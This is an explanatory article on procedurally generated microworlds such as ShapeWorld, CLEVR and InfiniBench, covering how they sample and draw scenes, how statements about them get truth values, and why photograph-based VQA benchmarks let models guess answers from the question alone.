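# Procedurally generated microworlds for testing visual reasoning

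## Why visual reasoning is tested on artificial scenes

A procedurally generated microworld is a small artificial scene, usually a handful of coloured shapes, that a computer program creates to test how well an AI model handles pictures and statements about them. For example, the program might choose two green squares, a red square, a blue circle and a yellow triangle, give each a position, draw the image, and pair it with the statement "Most squares are green". The model must then judge from the image whether the statement is true.

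A program that draws a scene from a list of objects can use the same list to work out the answers, so nobody has to label the image by hand. If the list contains three squares and two are green, the statement "more than half of the squares are green" is true. If the program made one of the green squares red, the statement would be false, though the image would be nearly identical. *SHAPEWORLD* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2017) describes software from Cambridge that produces items of this kind, and calls the list of objects and their attributes a world model. AI researchers also use that term for what a system learns to predict about its surroundings, but here it means only the list. A program that samples world models, draws them and works out the answers is a generator.

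Researchers took up such scenes after tests on photographs had misled them, mostly between 2015 and 2017.

### Question answering on photographs

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) turned it into a large public test in *VQA*. They had online workers write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from an existing collection, and told them to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any human could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers answered each question, and a model's answer earned full marks if at least three of the ten had given it.

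The test followed the usual practice in machine learning. Researchers split one collection of examples into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they hold back. A model that has only memorised its training examples will fail on the test data, so researchers take a good score there as a sign that the model has learned the task. A fixed benchmark is a finished test set on which researchers compare their models' scores. Agrawal and colleagues protected their benchmark by keeping the results on one portion of the test data private and treating a large gap between a model's score on that portion and its public score as a warning sign.

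These precautions catch memorising, but they don't catch a model that exploits a regularity running through the whole collection. The training and test items come from the same source, so both contain the regularity, and the model loses no marks for relying on it.

### Answers without the image

There were many such regularities. Agrawal and colleagues' model that received only the question scored 50.39%. Their best model, which also received the image, scored 57.75%, and people scored 83.30%. On questions that begin "How many", adding the image lowered accuracy from 43.78% to 40.33%, while people reached 86.32%. Researchers call a model that gets only one of the two inputs a single-modality baseline, and its score roughly measures how much of a test a model can pass by guessing.

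*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed where the guesses came from. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would be right 87% of the time. The workers had written their questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked about a clock tower, for example, only when there was one.

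Balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not have stopped models from guessing the answer from the question alone. Even if "yes" and "no" were equally common overall, the answer to "Is there a clock" would still nearly always be "yes". Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the data question by question. For each photograph and question, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the same question had a different answer. On the balanced set, three image-using models trained on the original data lost between 6.1 and 6.8 percentage points of accuracy. A model that saw only the question lost 6.8, so the image-using models had apparently relied on much the same regularities. After retraining on the balanced data, the best model's lead over the question-only model grew from 12 points to 16.

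Using photographs limited this repair. Workers could find no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions, for instance because few people photograph bananas that aren't yellow. For about 9%, the new answer was the same as the old one. *Loss re-scaling VQA* (2020) cites later work that still found the balanced set biased, and reports that many models perform much worse on VQA-CP, a version of the data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing.

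Drawings are easier to balance than photographs. *Yin and Yang* (2015) balanced yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by having workers move or swap objects until the answer changed. From there, it is a small step to have a program make the changes.

Besides the problem of guessing, researchers could not tell very different models apart by their scores. Kuhnle's 2020 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Evaluating visually grounded language capabilities using microworlds*, reviews the models that followed the 2015 test. Some combined image and question in more elaborate ways, some learned to weight the relevant parts of the image, some added a memory, and some assembled a different network for each question. Their scores rose along one smooth curve, with little sign that the approaches differed. Tuning a simple early model raised its score by about four points, to the level of its first successors.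 Kuhnle thinks it unlikely that such different mechanisms would all help equally, and attributes the similar gains to the benchmark.

That argument rests on plausibility, but a direct comparison supports it. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) tested a model that assembles a network to fit each question. On photographs, it scored 55.1%, against 54.1% for a more conventional model. On SHAPES, a set of artificial images of coloured shapes, it scored 90.6%, while a conventional model of the same type scored 65.3%, barely better than the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer. The comparison is imperfect because Andreas and colleagues wrote the shape questions to require several steps of reasoning, which their model was designed for, and gave the model an extra component for the photographs. Even so, its lead was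 25 points on the shapes and only one point on the photographs.

A low score on photographs was also hard to interpret. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) ask whether a model fails because it did not recognise the objects, reasoned badly, or lacked some piece of common knowledge. A single accuracy figure cannot show which. They named their generated test set partly after Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

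### Testing an application and testing an ability

Kuhnle traces these troubles to confusion about what the tests were for. Kuhnle's example is counting. To find out whether a system has learned to count, you would probably gather pictures with several objects in them, ask how many there are, and make more pictures if you couldn't find enough for every number. Then you might check whether the system can tell five from six, add other objects to distract it, and look for a pattern in its mistakes. Research on visual question answering instead began, roughly, by downloading a mass of photographs, asking strangers to write questions about them, and treating accuracy on the questions that start with "How many" as a measure of counting.

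The second procedure suits tasks such as speech recognition. Nobody can write down the rules by which a sound wave becomes a word, so the best description of the task is a large sample of real speech, and a system that gets one more word in a hundred right is a better product. Kuhnle calls this kind of testing application-focused evaluation. Counting, by contrast, has rules that anyone can state, and we expect a system that has learned them to cope with scenes unlike any it met in training. A test of counting should isolate that ability from everything else and give a result close to a yes or a no. Realistic pictures add nothing to such a test, since counting is the same whatever one counts. Kuhnle grants, however, that abstract shapes would make a poor benchmark for a system that has to estimate the size of a crowd.

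On this view, the VQA data were too contrived to stand in for a real application and too uncontrolled to isolate an ability. Agrawal and colleagues had uses in mind, such as helping visually impaired people, but their questions came from paid workers who were trying to outwit an imaginary robot. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017), in *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing*, add that the photographs reflect what people like to photograph, so the animals are mostly cats and dogs, and the sports mostly baseball and tennis. Workers whose pay depends on speed also tend to write simple sentences.

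Kuhnle's distinction also explains why a fixed benchmark suits ranking models, which requires the same items for all of them and some limit on how often each may try. A generator is better for understanding one model, because the tester needs to change the items in response to its mistakes. Each such change takes only a new setting in a generator, whereas with photographs it takes another round of collecting, and Goyal and colleagues ended up with about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Kuhnle and Copestake treat a ShapeWorld dataset as a process. They fix the configuration, such as the allowed colours, numbers of objects and kinds of statement, and the software then produces as many items as the experiment needs.

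Fixed benchmarks have since developed another weakness, which is that a model may already have been trained on the questions. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey of tests for models that handle several kinds of input, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) point out that developers now train on web-scale data that outsiders cannot inspect, while many test items come from exams, textbooks and web pages. Some testers have responded with tests that keep changing, and a generator suits this approach because it can supply a new item every time. It gives less protection against familiarity with the type of item, since the code for generators such as ShapeWorld is also public.

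### Unit tests for models

In software engineering, a unit test is a short program that checks one function by itself. It runs the function on chosen inputs, including some that users would rarely supply, and reports a pass or a fail. Kuhnle proposes testing deep learning models similarly. Each unit test is one complete configuration of the generator, such as images of up to six shapes with statements that compare two numbers. The tester assumes that the model lacks the ability being tested unless its accuracy comes close to 100%. A two-point gain, which would count as progress on a photograph benchmark, is not evidence of a new ability here.

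The idea had a precedent in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015), which introduced the text-only bAbI tasks and compared them to software tests. In one bAbI task, the model reads that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football, and must answer where the football is.

The comparison with unit tests in software breaks down because, as Kuhnle concedes, an ability has no clear boundaries the way a function does. A test of counting can be narrowed to counting objects in one particular arrangement, or among a certain number of distractors, or broadened into a test of arithmetic. Testers can easily misjudge these boundaries. A 2016 theoretical analysis cited by Kuhnle showed that eighteen of the twenty bAbI tasks, which had seemed to test separate skills, were variations on a single puzzle about which thing contains which. So a model's success on a counting test means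 little unless one knows which scenes the test included.

Programmers who practise test-driven development write tests before code, whereas Kuhnle expects someone testing a model to start with a crude test, see what the model gets wrong, and design the next test accordingly.

### From the blocks world to ShapeWorld

Around 1970, long before these tests, AI researchers at MIT used the word "microworld" for simplified domains in which they could study intelligent behaviour without the complications of real life. The best known was the blocks world, a set of simple blocks on a table. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which dates from 1968 to 1970, followed typed English instructions to move simulated blocks and answered questions about them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed that success in a microworld would carry over to the wider world. Johnson and colleagues cite SHRDLU as one of the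 first demonstrations of how brittle hand-programmed understanding is.

In the 2010s, researchers revived microworlds to test models that learn from examples and receive only raw input. Winograd had used his to develop a working program, which had direct access to the description of its blocks. Among the new microworlds, the bAbI tasks used only text. SHAPES added pictures in late 2015, with 244 different yes/no questions. CLEVR followed in December 2016 and was much larger, with 100,000 images of cubes, spheres and cylinders and nearly a million generated questions, about 853,000 of them unique.

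Johnson and colleagues wrote of the "CLEVR universe". The older word "microworld" returned with ShapeWorld, which Kuhnle developed largely in parallel with CLEVR and published with Copestake in 2017. They defined microworlds as "small and self-contained artificial scenarios". The two systems have much in common, but most researchers used CLEVR as a fixed set of questions, which ShapeWorld doesn't have. Kuhnle observes that, as with other fixed benchmarks, the field was again competing over tiny gains once models had passed about 95%. ShapeWorld still contains a symbolic description like the one SHRDLU worked from, but the model gets only the pixels and a sentence. The generator uses the description's list of objects to decide which answer is right.

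## How a generator samples a scene and draws it

ShapeWorld samples the world model first and derives the image and the statement from it. Kuhnle prints an example for a black image, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, with five objects. Rearranged as a table, the objects are:

| Object | Shape | Colour | Shade | Centre (x, y) | Extent (x, y) | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross | yellow | −0.24 | 0.47, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.06 |
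| 2 | cross | red | 0.26 | 0.49, 0.65 | 0.08, 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 | pentagon | yellow | −0.16 | 0.15, 0.91 | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 4 | circle | red | −0.12 | 0.80, 0.37 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 5 | cross | yellow | −0.42 | 0.92, 0.73 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.73 |

Positions are fractions of the image's width and height, measured from the top left corner, so the pentagon sits near the bottom left. Extent is how far a shape stretches in each direction, also as a fraction of the image, and rotation is a fraction of a full turn. A negative shade shifts the colour towards black and a positive one towards white, so the fifth object is a rather dark yellow cross.

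The program needs only the table and a few settings for the whole image, such as its size and background colour, to draw the picture. The table holds ten words and thirty numbers. The model under test instead receives 12,288 numbers (a red, green and blue value for each of the 4,096 pixels) and has to recover from them whatever the statement is about.

Since the list exists separately from the image, a tester can also give a model the list instead of the image. Johnson and colleagues note that CLEVR's lists could replace the vision part of a system with "perfect sight". A model that fails on the images but succeeds with the list probably has trouble recognising objects, whereas a model that fails with both has trouble with the reasoning or the language. Kuhnle suggests the same use for ShapeWorld, and also replacing the sentence with its grammatical structure to take parsing out of the test.

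### Which attributes a statement can mention

Kuhnle divides the attributes into primary ones, which a statement can mention, and secondary ones, which only affect the drawing. Some primary attributes are absolute, meaning that a value such as "red" makes sense by itself. Others are relative and make sense only in comparison. In ShapeWorld, for example, a square can be bigger than another square, but it can't simply be "big".

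| Attribute | Kind | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | primary | 1 to 15 |
| Shape | primary, absolute | circle, cross, ellipse, pentagon, rectangle, semicircle, square, triangle |
| Colour | primary, absolute | blue, cyan, green, grey, magenta, red, yellow |
| Size | primary, relative | 0.1 to 0.25 |
| Shade | primary, relative | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Centre | primary, relative | anywhere, or close to another object |
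| Depth (which object is in front) | primary, relative | follows from the overlaps |
| Distortion (width divided by height, for elongated shapes) | secondary | 2 to 3 |
| Rotation | secondary | any angle |
| Texture | secondary | solid |
| Image size and background | secondary | 64 × 64 pixels, black |
| Maximum overlap | secondary | none, or 25% |
| Pixel noise | secondary | none |

Secondary attributes can be visible in the image. A square may be tilted, for example, but no ShapeWorld statement mentions the tilt, so a model has to learn that a tilted square is still a square.

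Kuhnle mislabels the size range as an area. Fifteen objects that each covered a tenth of the image would overfill it. The step-by-step summary in the same thesis applies the range to an object's extent instead, which makes objects about 6 to 16 pixels across. The five-object example includes extents of 0.08 and a shade of −0.42, which are slightly outside the usual ranges, presumably because Kuhnle generated it with other settings.

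A tester can change all of these settings. In their 2017 experiments, Kuhnle and Copestake used white instead of grey, somewhat larger objects and a little random pixel noise. Kuhnle's thesis leaves out the noise and the option of varying textures and backgrounds, because plain scenes turned out to be complex enough to give interesting results.

### Sampling, rejecting and drawing

Given these settings, the program builds a scene in five steps:

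1. Choose the number of objects, for instance five.
2. Draw a candidate object. Pick a shape and a colour from the lists, and pick its size, shade, rotation and centre at random from their ranges.
3. Discard the candidate if it sticks out of the image, if it overlaps another object too much, or if it touches an object of the same colour with too similar a shade. Then draw a new one.
4. When there are five objects, sort them by how much of each one lies in an overlap.
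5. Draw them in that order, and store the list and the image together.

The third step uses rejection sampling, which means drawing candidates at random and discarding those that break a constraint. This keeps the image in agreement with the list. If the program placed a small circle entirely behind a large square, the list would contain two objects but the image would show one, so a model that correctly reported what it saw would lose marks. Kuhnle therefore either forbids overlap or allows at most 25% of a shape to be hidden behind another.

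The rule about colour deals with a similar problem. Two touching red squares of the same shade would merge into one blob, and nobody could tell from the image how many there were. Kuhnle allows same-coloured objects to touch only if their shades differ by at least 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. This is strict, since the usual shades span only 0.8. If the program draws both shades uniformly from that range, about one pair in seven differs by enough.

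The sorting step also helps visibility. When two objects overlap, the program draws the one that would lose the larger share of its area if covered last, so that it appears in front. A small circle lying across the edge of a large square goes on top, because the overlap is a large part of the circle and a small part of the square. After this step, the same list always produces the same image, unless the tester has switched on pixel noise.

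A rejection rule is easy to write because the tester only has to describe what is unacceptable, not how to build an acceptable scene. The same method can also exclude, say, all red squares. But the program wastes work in crowded scenes. Fifteen squares of the usual sizes would cover about half the image on average, so many candidates for the last few places will overlap another object. Rejection also biases the surviving scenes, for instance toward small objects, because large ones are rejected more often.

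Even the permitted overlaps make the test harder. On simple statements that an object exists, most of the models that Kuhnle trained scored about 97% with overlaps and 99% without. On statements that two objects exist, such as "A square exists besides a green shape", the gap was 7 to 9 points for most models. A tester who wants to measure reasoning rather than recognition of half-hidden shapes might therefore forbid overlap. But this removes statements with "behind" and "in front of" from the test, because in a flat world they only make sense for objects that overlap.

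### What "unlimited" means

Kuhnle's slides *Deep learning evaluation using ShapeWorld* list "unlimited amount" as the first advantage of artificial data over real-world data. Some arithmetic shows in what sense this is true.

Eight shapes and seven colours make 56 pairings. If we ignore everything except shape and colour, a scene with five objects is a selection of five pairings, where the order doesn't matter and the same pairing may occur more than once. The number of ways to select k items from m kinds on these terms is C(m + k − 1, k), where C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For five objects this gives

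C(60, 5) = 5,461,512.

Adding up all scenes with one to fifteen objects gives C(71, 15) − 1, or about 915 trillion.

This count ignores where the objects are. If we also record each centre to the nearest pixel, each object has 56 × 4,096 possibilities, and five objects have roughly (56 × 4,096)⁵ / 5!, or 5 × 10²⁴. Size, shade and rotation would increase the number further, while the rejection rules reduce it. Even if those rules removed nine scenes in ten, the chance of a repeat among 500,000 scenes would be less than one in a trillion. So a model can't succeed on new ShapeWorld scenes by memorising old ones.

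But new scenes can still be made entirely of familiar parts. The first version of ShapeWorld had a vocabulary of far fewer than 100 content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and sampling cannot add a hexagon to its list of shapes. The repetition is most obvious in small scenes. A dataset of 500,000 images with one object each would show each of the 56 pairings of shape and colour about 9,000 times, in different places and at different angles. Someone who had seen the first thousand images would learn little from the rest, and a model might well memorise the 56 kinds of object instead of learning to handle shape and colour separately.

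In practice, computing time also limits the supply of data. Kuhnle and Copestake described ShapeWorld as sampling data during training so that no item would be repeated. In a later thesis, Kuhnle found that generating the data took much longer than training on it, and so generated a training set of 500,000 items once for each kind of statement, plus 10,000 items each for validation and testing, and reused them for all the models. A training run of 100,000 steps, with 64 items per step, went through the training set about thirteen times. Kuhnle could still generate another dataset after seeing the results.

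### CLEVR's solid objects

CLEVR's scenes also begin as lists of objects on a plane, but the plane is a floor that a camera views from an angle. Its cubes, spheres and cylinders come in two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds. The same formula as before gives C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 selections of five objects, about fourteen times as many as in ShapeWorld. Johnson and colleagues count size as part of an object's kind because CLEVR has only two sizes, so "large" is a property an object has by itself, like "red".

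For each image, Johnson and colleagues' program samples a scene graph, which lists the objects and records which ones are to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind which others. Each scene has three to ten objects with random attributes and positions. Blender, a free 3D graphics program, then renders the scene. The positions of the lights and camera vary slightly from one image to the next.

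Here, too, the generator restricts where objects can stand. They must not intersect, and each must be at least partly visible. Their centres in the image must also be some distance apart, both horizontally and vertically. Without this margin, it would be unclear in some pairs which object was to the left of the other.

CLEVR's extra machinery gives its images depth, perspective, shadows and reflections, like those in photographs. A model has to recognise a cube from different sides and allow for distance when a large cylinder looks small. But the tester gives up some control over what the model sees. In ShapeWorld, the tester sets a numerical limit on overlap, whereas CLEVR's rule that objects be "at least partly visible" allows both an object with a clipped corner and one that is mostly hidden. Reflections and light also change the colour of a metal ball's pixels in ways the list does not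 record. These complications are small compared with those in photographs, but each is another possible reason for a wrong answer.

Johnson and colleagues also published the code that renders new images and generates questions about them, so CLEVR is in principle as open-ended as ShapeWorld.

### Furnished rooms

Recent generators produce much more realistic scenes. In *InfiniBench*, Wang, Xue and Gao (2025) describe a three-stage generator that turns a written request, such as "Generate a living room with seating for 12 people", into a video of a furnished room. They use it to test vision-language models, which are large pretrained models that take images and text and answer in text.

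In the first, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) translates the request into constraints written as code. A request for a dining room might become a rule requiring one table with three to six chairs facing it. Wang and colleagues give the language model a list of the available objects and commands, along with worked examples.

The second stage searches for a layout that meets the constraints by moving, turning, adding and removing objects, and it undoes any change that makes two objects collide. Earlier programs placed the large furniture first and then often had no space left for the chairs. Wang and colleagues let the search move a table and its chairs as a single group. If the search still fails, the program sends the language model a map of the room and a list of the unmet constraints, and the language model revises its code. For example, if three monitors don't fit on a desk, it can specify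 a larger desk. The process usually settles within five rounds.

The third stage plans a path for the camera. The program picks the nearest object that the video still has to show, tries random viewpoints around it, and rejects those that are inside furniture, cut off part of the object, or have too much blocking the view of it. It then finds the shortest clear path to the chosen viewpoint and goes on to the next object. Finally, Blender renders the frames.

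The generator still has a complete list of objects to work out answers from, and it rejects unsuitable candidates much as ShapeWorld does, but its scenes follow the tester's request less exactly. ShapeWorld keeps drawing until it has exactly the number of objects it needs, while Wang and colleagues' program approximates the request. For rooms with many objects, it scored 0.98 out of 1 on matching the requested number in their main comparison and 0.92 in a separate test of its components. For rooms with much of the floor occupied, it scored 0.91. The original layout program that Wang and colleagues built on scored 0.64 on the number of objects. Three systems in which a language model places the furniture itself scored between 0.88 and 0.93, but with 9 to 14 pairs of colliding objects per room.

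That original program is *Infinigen Indoors* (2024), which comes with a guarantee that "no hidden biases are possible" because every rule is in public code and none comes from scanned rooms. A tester can look up why chairs face tables, but the rooms can still be biased because the rules may interact in ways that nobody noticed. InfiniBench weakens the guarantee further because a language model now writes some of the rules, and the model's tendencies are not recorded in the code.

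Video also makes mistakes harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to overestimate the number of objects, and they suspect that the models counted the same object again when it came back into view. If so, a model that gives a wrong total may be able to count but fail to recognise a chair from another side, or fail to remember it. To find out, a tester would have to show the same objects in a single image, which is roughly the format ShapeWorld uses.

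### Time

Realistic images also take longer to make and to learn from. Kuhnle trained several question-answering models on both ShapeWorld and CLEVR, using one graphics processor for each run. On ShapeWorld, most models needed 2 to 3 hours for 100,000 steps. On CLEVR, most needed 19 to 26 hours, and a few up to 40. Much of the difference probably comes from image size. A CLEVR image in these experiments had 320 × 240 pixels, nearly nineteen times as many as a ShapeWorld image, and still had about nine times as many regions to process after the network's first layers.

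These figures leave out the time spent generating the data, which was considerable for ShapeWorld. Once the data exist, a tester can train a model, look at its mistakes, and train another on the same day, which suits the step-by-step testing that Kuhnle recommends.

Wang and colleagues test models that others have already trained, so rendering is the slow step for them. At the recommended quality, a frame took about five minutes to render, so a 100-frame video would take over eight hours. They cut the number of light paths that Blender traces for each pixel from 8,192 to 128 or fewer, and had it smooth out the resulting noise. The frames looked nearly the same, with some fine textures slightly blurred.

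Kuhnle concludes from the comparison with CLEVR that CLEVR's scenes could be simpler without any loss of insight. That is plausible for statements about colour, number and position on a plane, which don't depend on depth, but it doesn't hold for abilities that involve a viewpoint. When Wang and colleagues raised the camera from 1 metre to 2.5 metres in the same rooms, the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, on counting objects rose from 55.5 to 69.1. ShapeWorld couldn't test this effect because its flat scenes have no camera to move.

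## How a statement about the scene gets its truth value

Once a generator has its list of objects, it needs sentences about them and a way to tell which are true. ShapeWorld takes its method from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that explains the meaning of a sentence by stating the conditions under which it is true. Kuhnle and Copestake cite Richard Montague, who argued in 1970 that English could be treated as a formal language. In this approach, a sentence corresponds to a logical formula that is true or false of a given description of the world, which in ShapeWorld is the list of objects. "There is a blue circle" becomes "there is an object whose shape is circle and whose colour is blue", and the program checks the formula by going down the list, without using the image.

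### Checking a sentence against the list

Kuhnle builds statements from parts, each with its own rule. The simplest part is the attribute. "Red" applies to an object if the list gives its colour as red, however dark or pale the shade. "Round" applies to circles, semicircles and ellipses. A phrase such as "red cross" applies to an object if both words do.

A relation such as "to the left of" needs two objects. If the first has its centre at (x, y) and the second at (x′, y′), the first is clearly to the left of the second when

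x′ − x > max(ε, |y′ − y|),

where ε is a minimum distance. So the first object must be further left by more than ε, and the horizontal distance must also exceed the vertical one. The first object is clearly *not* to the left when x′ − x < −ε, which means that it is further right by more than ε. Some pairs of objects meet neither condition.

In an existential statement, "a cross" means "at least one cross". "A cross is to the left of a pentagon" is true if some object on the list is a cross and is clearly to the left of a pentagon. It is false if every object on the list either isn't a cross or is clearly not to the left of any pentagon.

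The five-object scene from the previous section has yellow crosses at (0.47, 0.28) and (0.92, 0.73), a red cross at (0.49, 0.65), a yellow pentagon at (0.15, 0.91) and a red circle at (0.80, 0.37). Subtracting each cross's x from the pentagon's gives

- 0.15 − 0.47 = −0.32,
- 0.15 − 0.49 = −0.34,
- 0.15 − 0.92 = −0.77.

"A cross is to the left of a pentagon" is false as long as ε is smaller than 0.32, because all three crosses are then clearly not to the left of the pentagon and the other two objects aren't crosses. The reverse, "A pentagon is to the left of a cross", is true because the pentagon is 0.34 further left than the red cross and only 0.26 lower.

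"Most" means "more than half". To check "Most crosses are yellow", the program counts the crosses and the yellow crosses, then divides the second number by the first. Two of the three crosses are yellow, and 2/3 is more than 1/2, so the statement is true. The yellow pentagon doesn't matter because the statement is only about crosses. "Most red shapes are crosses" is false because only one of the two red shapes is a cross, which is exactly half.

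Counting gets harder when the statement contains a relation, because some objects may be unclear cases. An example is "Most crosses are to the right of a pentagon", where the rule for "right" mirrors the rule for "left". The red cross and the lower yellow cross clearly qualify. The upper yellow cross is 0.32 further right than the pentagon but 0.63 higher, so it is unclear. The program marks the statement true only if the clear cases alone make up more than half of the crosses, and false only if adding the unclear ones would still not bring the share above half. Here two of the three crosses clearly qualify, so the statement is true. "All crosses are to the right of a pentagon" would be neither true nor false, because its truth depends on the unclear cross.

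These rules give words their literal meaning, which isn't always how people use them. "A cross is yellow" is true of the example scene, although a person would more likely say that two crosses are yellow. In the 2017 version, "two" meant "at least two". Kuhnle's thesis removes this ambiguity by always using numbers with "exactly", "at least", "more than" or a similar phrase.

### Borderline scenes

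"A circle is to the left of a cross" is neither true nor false in this scene. Two of the crosses are clearly to the left of the circle, so they can't make the statement true. The third is 0.12 further right than the circle and 0.36 lower, so one person might say that the circle is to the left of this cross, and another that the circle is above it. The statement isn't true, because the horizontal distance is smaller than the vertical one, and it isn't false, because the circle is not further right than this cross. ShapeWorld gives it a third truth value, "ambiguous", and discards the combination of image and statement.

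The program represents true as 1, ambiguous as 0 and false as −1. A statement joined by "and" gets the lowest value of its parts. If one part is ambiguous and the other is true, the whole statement is ambiguous and the program discards it, but if the other part is false, the whole statement is false whether the ambiguous part is true or not.

The third value is needed because the test is meant to work like a unit test, on which a model that has the ability should score close to 100%. Such a test can't contain items on which competent people would disagree. Kuhnle therefore chose wide "safe margins" instead of trying to match human judgments of ambiguity, which the thesis calls a research topic of its own. The thesis gives no value for ε.

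Discarding unclear cases removes many of the situations that a word covers. Suppose that two objects lie at random positions in a square image, and ignore ε. The first is to the left of the second half the time, and in half of those cases the vertical distance between them is larger than the horizontal distance. So "the first is to the left of the second" is true in a quarter of cases, false in half, and ambiguous in the remaining quarter, which the test leaves out.

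As a result, a perfect score doesn't show which meaning of "left" a model has learned. One model might have learned that "left" means any smaller x, and another that the horizontal distance must also exceed the vertical one. Their answers would differ only on the cases that ShapeWorld discards, so both would get every item right.

Words for size have similar gaps. Kuhnle counts one object as bigger than another only if both have the same shape, because people misjudge the relative size of some pairs of shapes. "The bigger square" is ambiguous unless the scene contains exactly two squares, while "the biggest square" also works with more than two.

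Johnson and colleagues dealt with unclear positions differently in CLEVR. The ordinary use of spatial words depends on the viewpoint and the context, and they found it difficult to generate questions that matched it, so they settled for a simple definition. One object is behind another if it is further along the floor in the direction the camera points, and the other relations work similarly. An object far behind another and slightly to its left still counts as being to its left. Apart from the small margins between objects, this rule gives every pair an answer, so CLEVR includes the diagonal cases. A model with a narrower but reasonable idea of "left" therefore loses marks.

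It is also possible to keep the vagueness. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, generated scenes of coloured shapes to test whether models can learn "big" and "small" as words that depend on what else is in the picture. An object counts as big if its area is above the threshold

T = Max − k × (Max − Min),

where Max and Min are the largest and smallest areas among the objects being compared. They took k = 0.29 from an earlier experiment, in which this value best fitted people's use of "tall", and assumed that "big" works the same way. Since people draw the line in slightly different places, they picked a new k for each scene from a normal distribution around 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.066.

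If the areas in a scene range from 30 to 120, the threshold with k = 0.29 is 93.9, so an object with an area of 90 is small. The same object is big if k is above 1/3, which happens about one time in four. The image doesn't show which k the program picked, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would sometimes be marked wrong. Two of the three models that Pezzelle and Fernández tested scored over 99% on statements with "biggest", which are unambiguous, but the best average on "big" and "small" was 94%. Some of that gap may come from the shifting threshold rather than from any weakness in the models. As a simplification, Pezzelle and Fernández also count every object that isn't big as small, so no object is medium-sized.

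### Making a false statement

About half of the test items need to be false, but most false statements picked at random would be too easy. In a scene with no magenta or semicircles, a model could reject "A magenta semicircle is above a green ellipse" just by checking for magenta.

ShapeWorld instead makes a false statement by taking a true one and usually changing one detail. In the example scene, "A circle is a red circle" is true, and changing the colour gives "A circle is a yellow circle", which is false. To get this right, a model has to detect that the yellow things are not circles, not just that the scene contains a circle and something yellow.

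The changed statement may also be true. For example, "A cross is yellow" is true of the scene, but so is "A cross is red". The program therefore evaluates the new statement against the list and accepts it only if it is clearly false. Kuhnle and Copestake also describe the opposite method, keeping the statement and pairing it with a second scene of which it is false. The program makes the same check there.

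Changing a detail can also produce a statement that is false in every possible scene. If the program changed the shape in "A circle is a red circle", the result might be "A circle is a red square", which a model could reject without looking at the image. Statements that are always true cause the same problem. Kuhnle distinguishes three cases:

| Statement | Problem | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A square is a red square. | repeats the shape, but the colour still has to be checked | accepted |
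| A square is a square. | true of any scene with a square in it | rejected |
| A square is a red circle. | false of any scene | rejected |

Before it processes the scene, the program records which attributes a statement mentions twice. In "A circle is a red circle", it can therefore change the colour but not the shape.

This screening covers only repeated shapes and colours. Kuhnle considered a full logical analysis, which would also cover positions and numbers, but judged it unnecessary for the simple statements in the thesis. A tester who joined number statements with "if and only if" would need the full analysis. For example, "More than two squares are red if and only if at least three squares are red" is true of every scene, but the program would have no rule to exclude it.

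The program can also check whether a word is redundant in a particular scene. If all the squares in an image are red, the word "red" in "A red square is above a circle" does not affect the statement's truth value, so a model can ignore it and still answer correctly. ShapeWorld accepts such statements by default, which keeps the wording varied but means that some items do not test every word they contain.

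### Where the sentences come from

ShapeWorld turns a statement's logical structure into English using the English Resource Grammar, a large set of hand-written rules that linguists have developed for general use. A lookup table links each part of a statement, such as "red", "to the left of" or "at most three", to a small piece of grammatical structure. The program joins the pieces, and the grammar turns the result into a sentence with the right endings and word order. A tester who adds a new shape needs to add only one entry to the table for the shape to occur in every kind of statement.

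The grammar can also recover the logical structure of a given sentence about a ShapeWorld scene, and the program can then check whether the sentence is true. This makes it possible to test models that describe images in their own words, as long as their sentences use only constructions that ShapeWorld covers. Kuhnle also produced simple existential statements in Chinese by swapping in a Chinese grammar and a new lookup table.

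ShapeWorld combines numbers and modifiers freely, so it produces some grammatical but unnatural sentences, such as "Not three squares are red" and "More than no shape is a square". Kuhnle accepted this because the models in the thesis learned their English from ShapeWorld. But a vision-language model has learned from ordinary text, so if it misjudges one of these sentences, the odd wording may be the cause. A tester can switch these combinations off.

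CLEVR's sentences come from templates. Each question belongs to one of 90 families, and a family has one template for a small program and, on average, four templates for the wording. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two wordings for each family themselves and had online workers rephrase them. The program consists of basic steps, such as filtering a set of objects by colour, finding the objects that stand in some relation to a given one, or counting. If we apply this method to the example scene, "How many yellow things are to the right of the red cross?" becomes:

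1. Start with all five objects.
2. Keep the red ones, then keep the crosses among them. This leaves the red cross.
3. Check that exactly one object is left.
4. Find everything to its right, which is the circle and the lower yellow cross.
5. Keep the yellow ones, which leaves the cross.
6. Count. The answer is 1.

If the check in step 3 fails, "the red cross" doesn't pick out exactly one object, so the question is ill-posed and CLEVR's generator discards it. The generator also discards questions with a superfluous condition, which Johnson and colleagues call degenerate. "What colour is the circle to the right of the red cross?" would be degenerate here because the scene has only one circle, which can be identified without the cross. CLEVR therefore rules out some of the redundancy that ShapeWorld allows by default.

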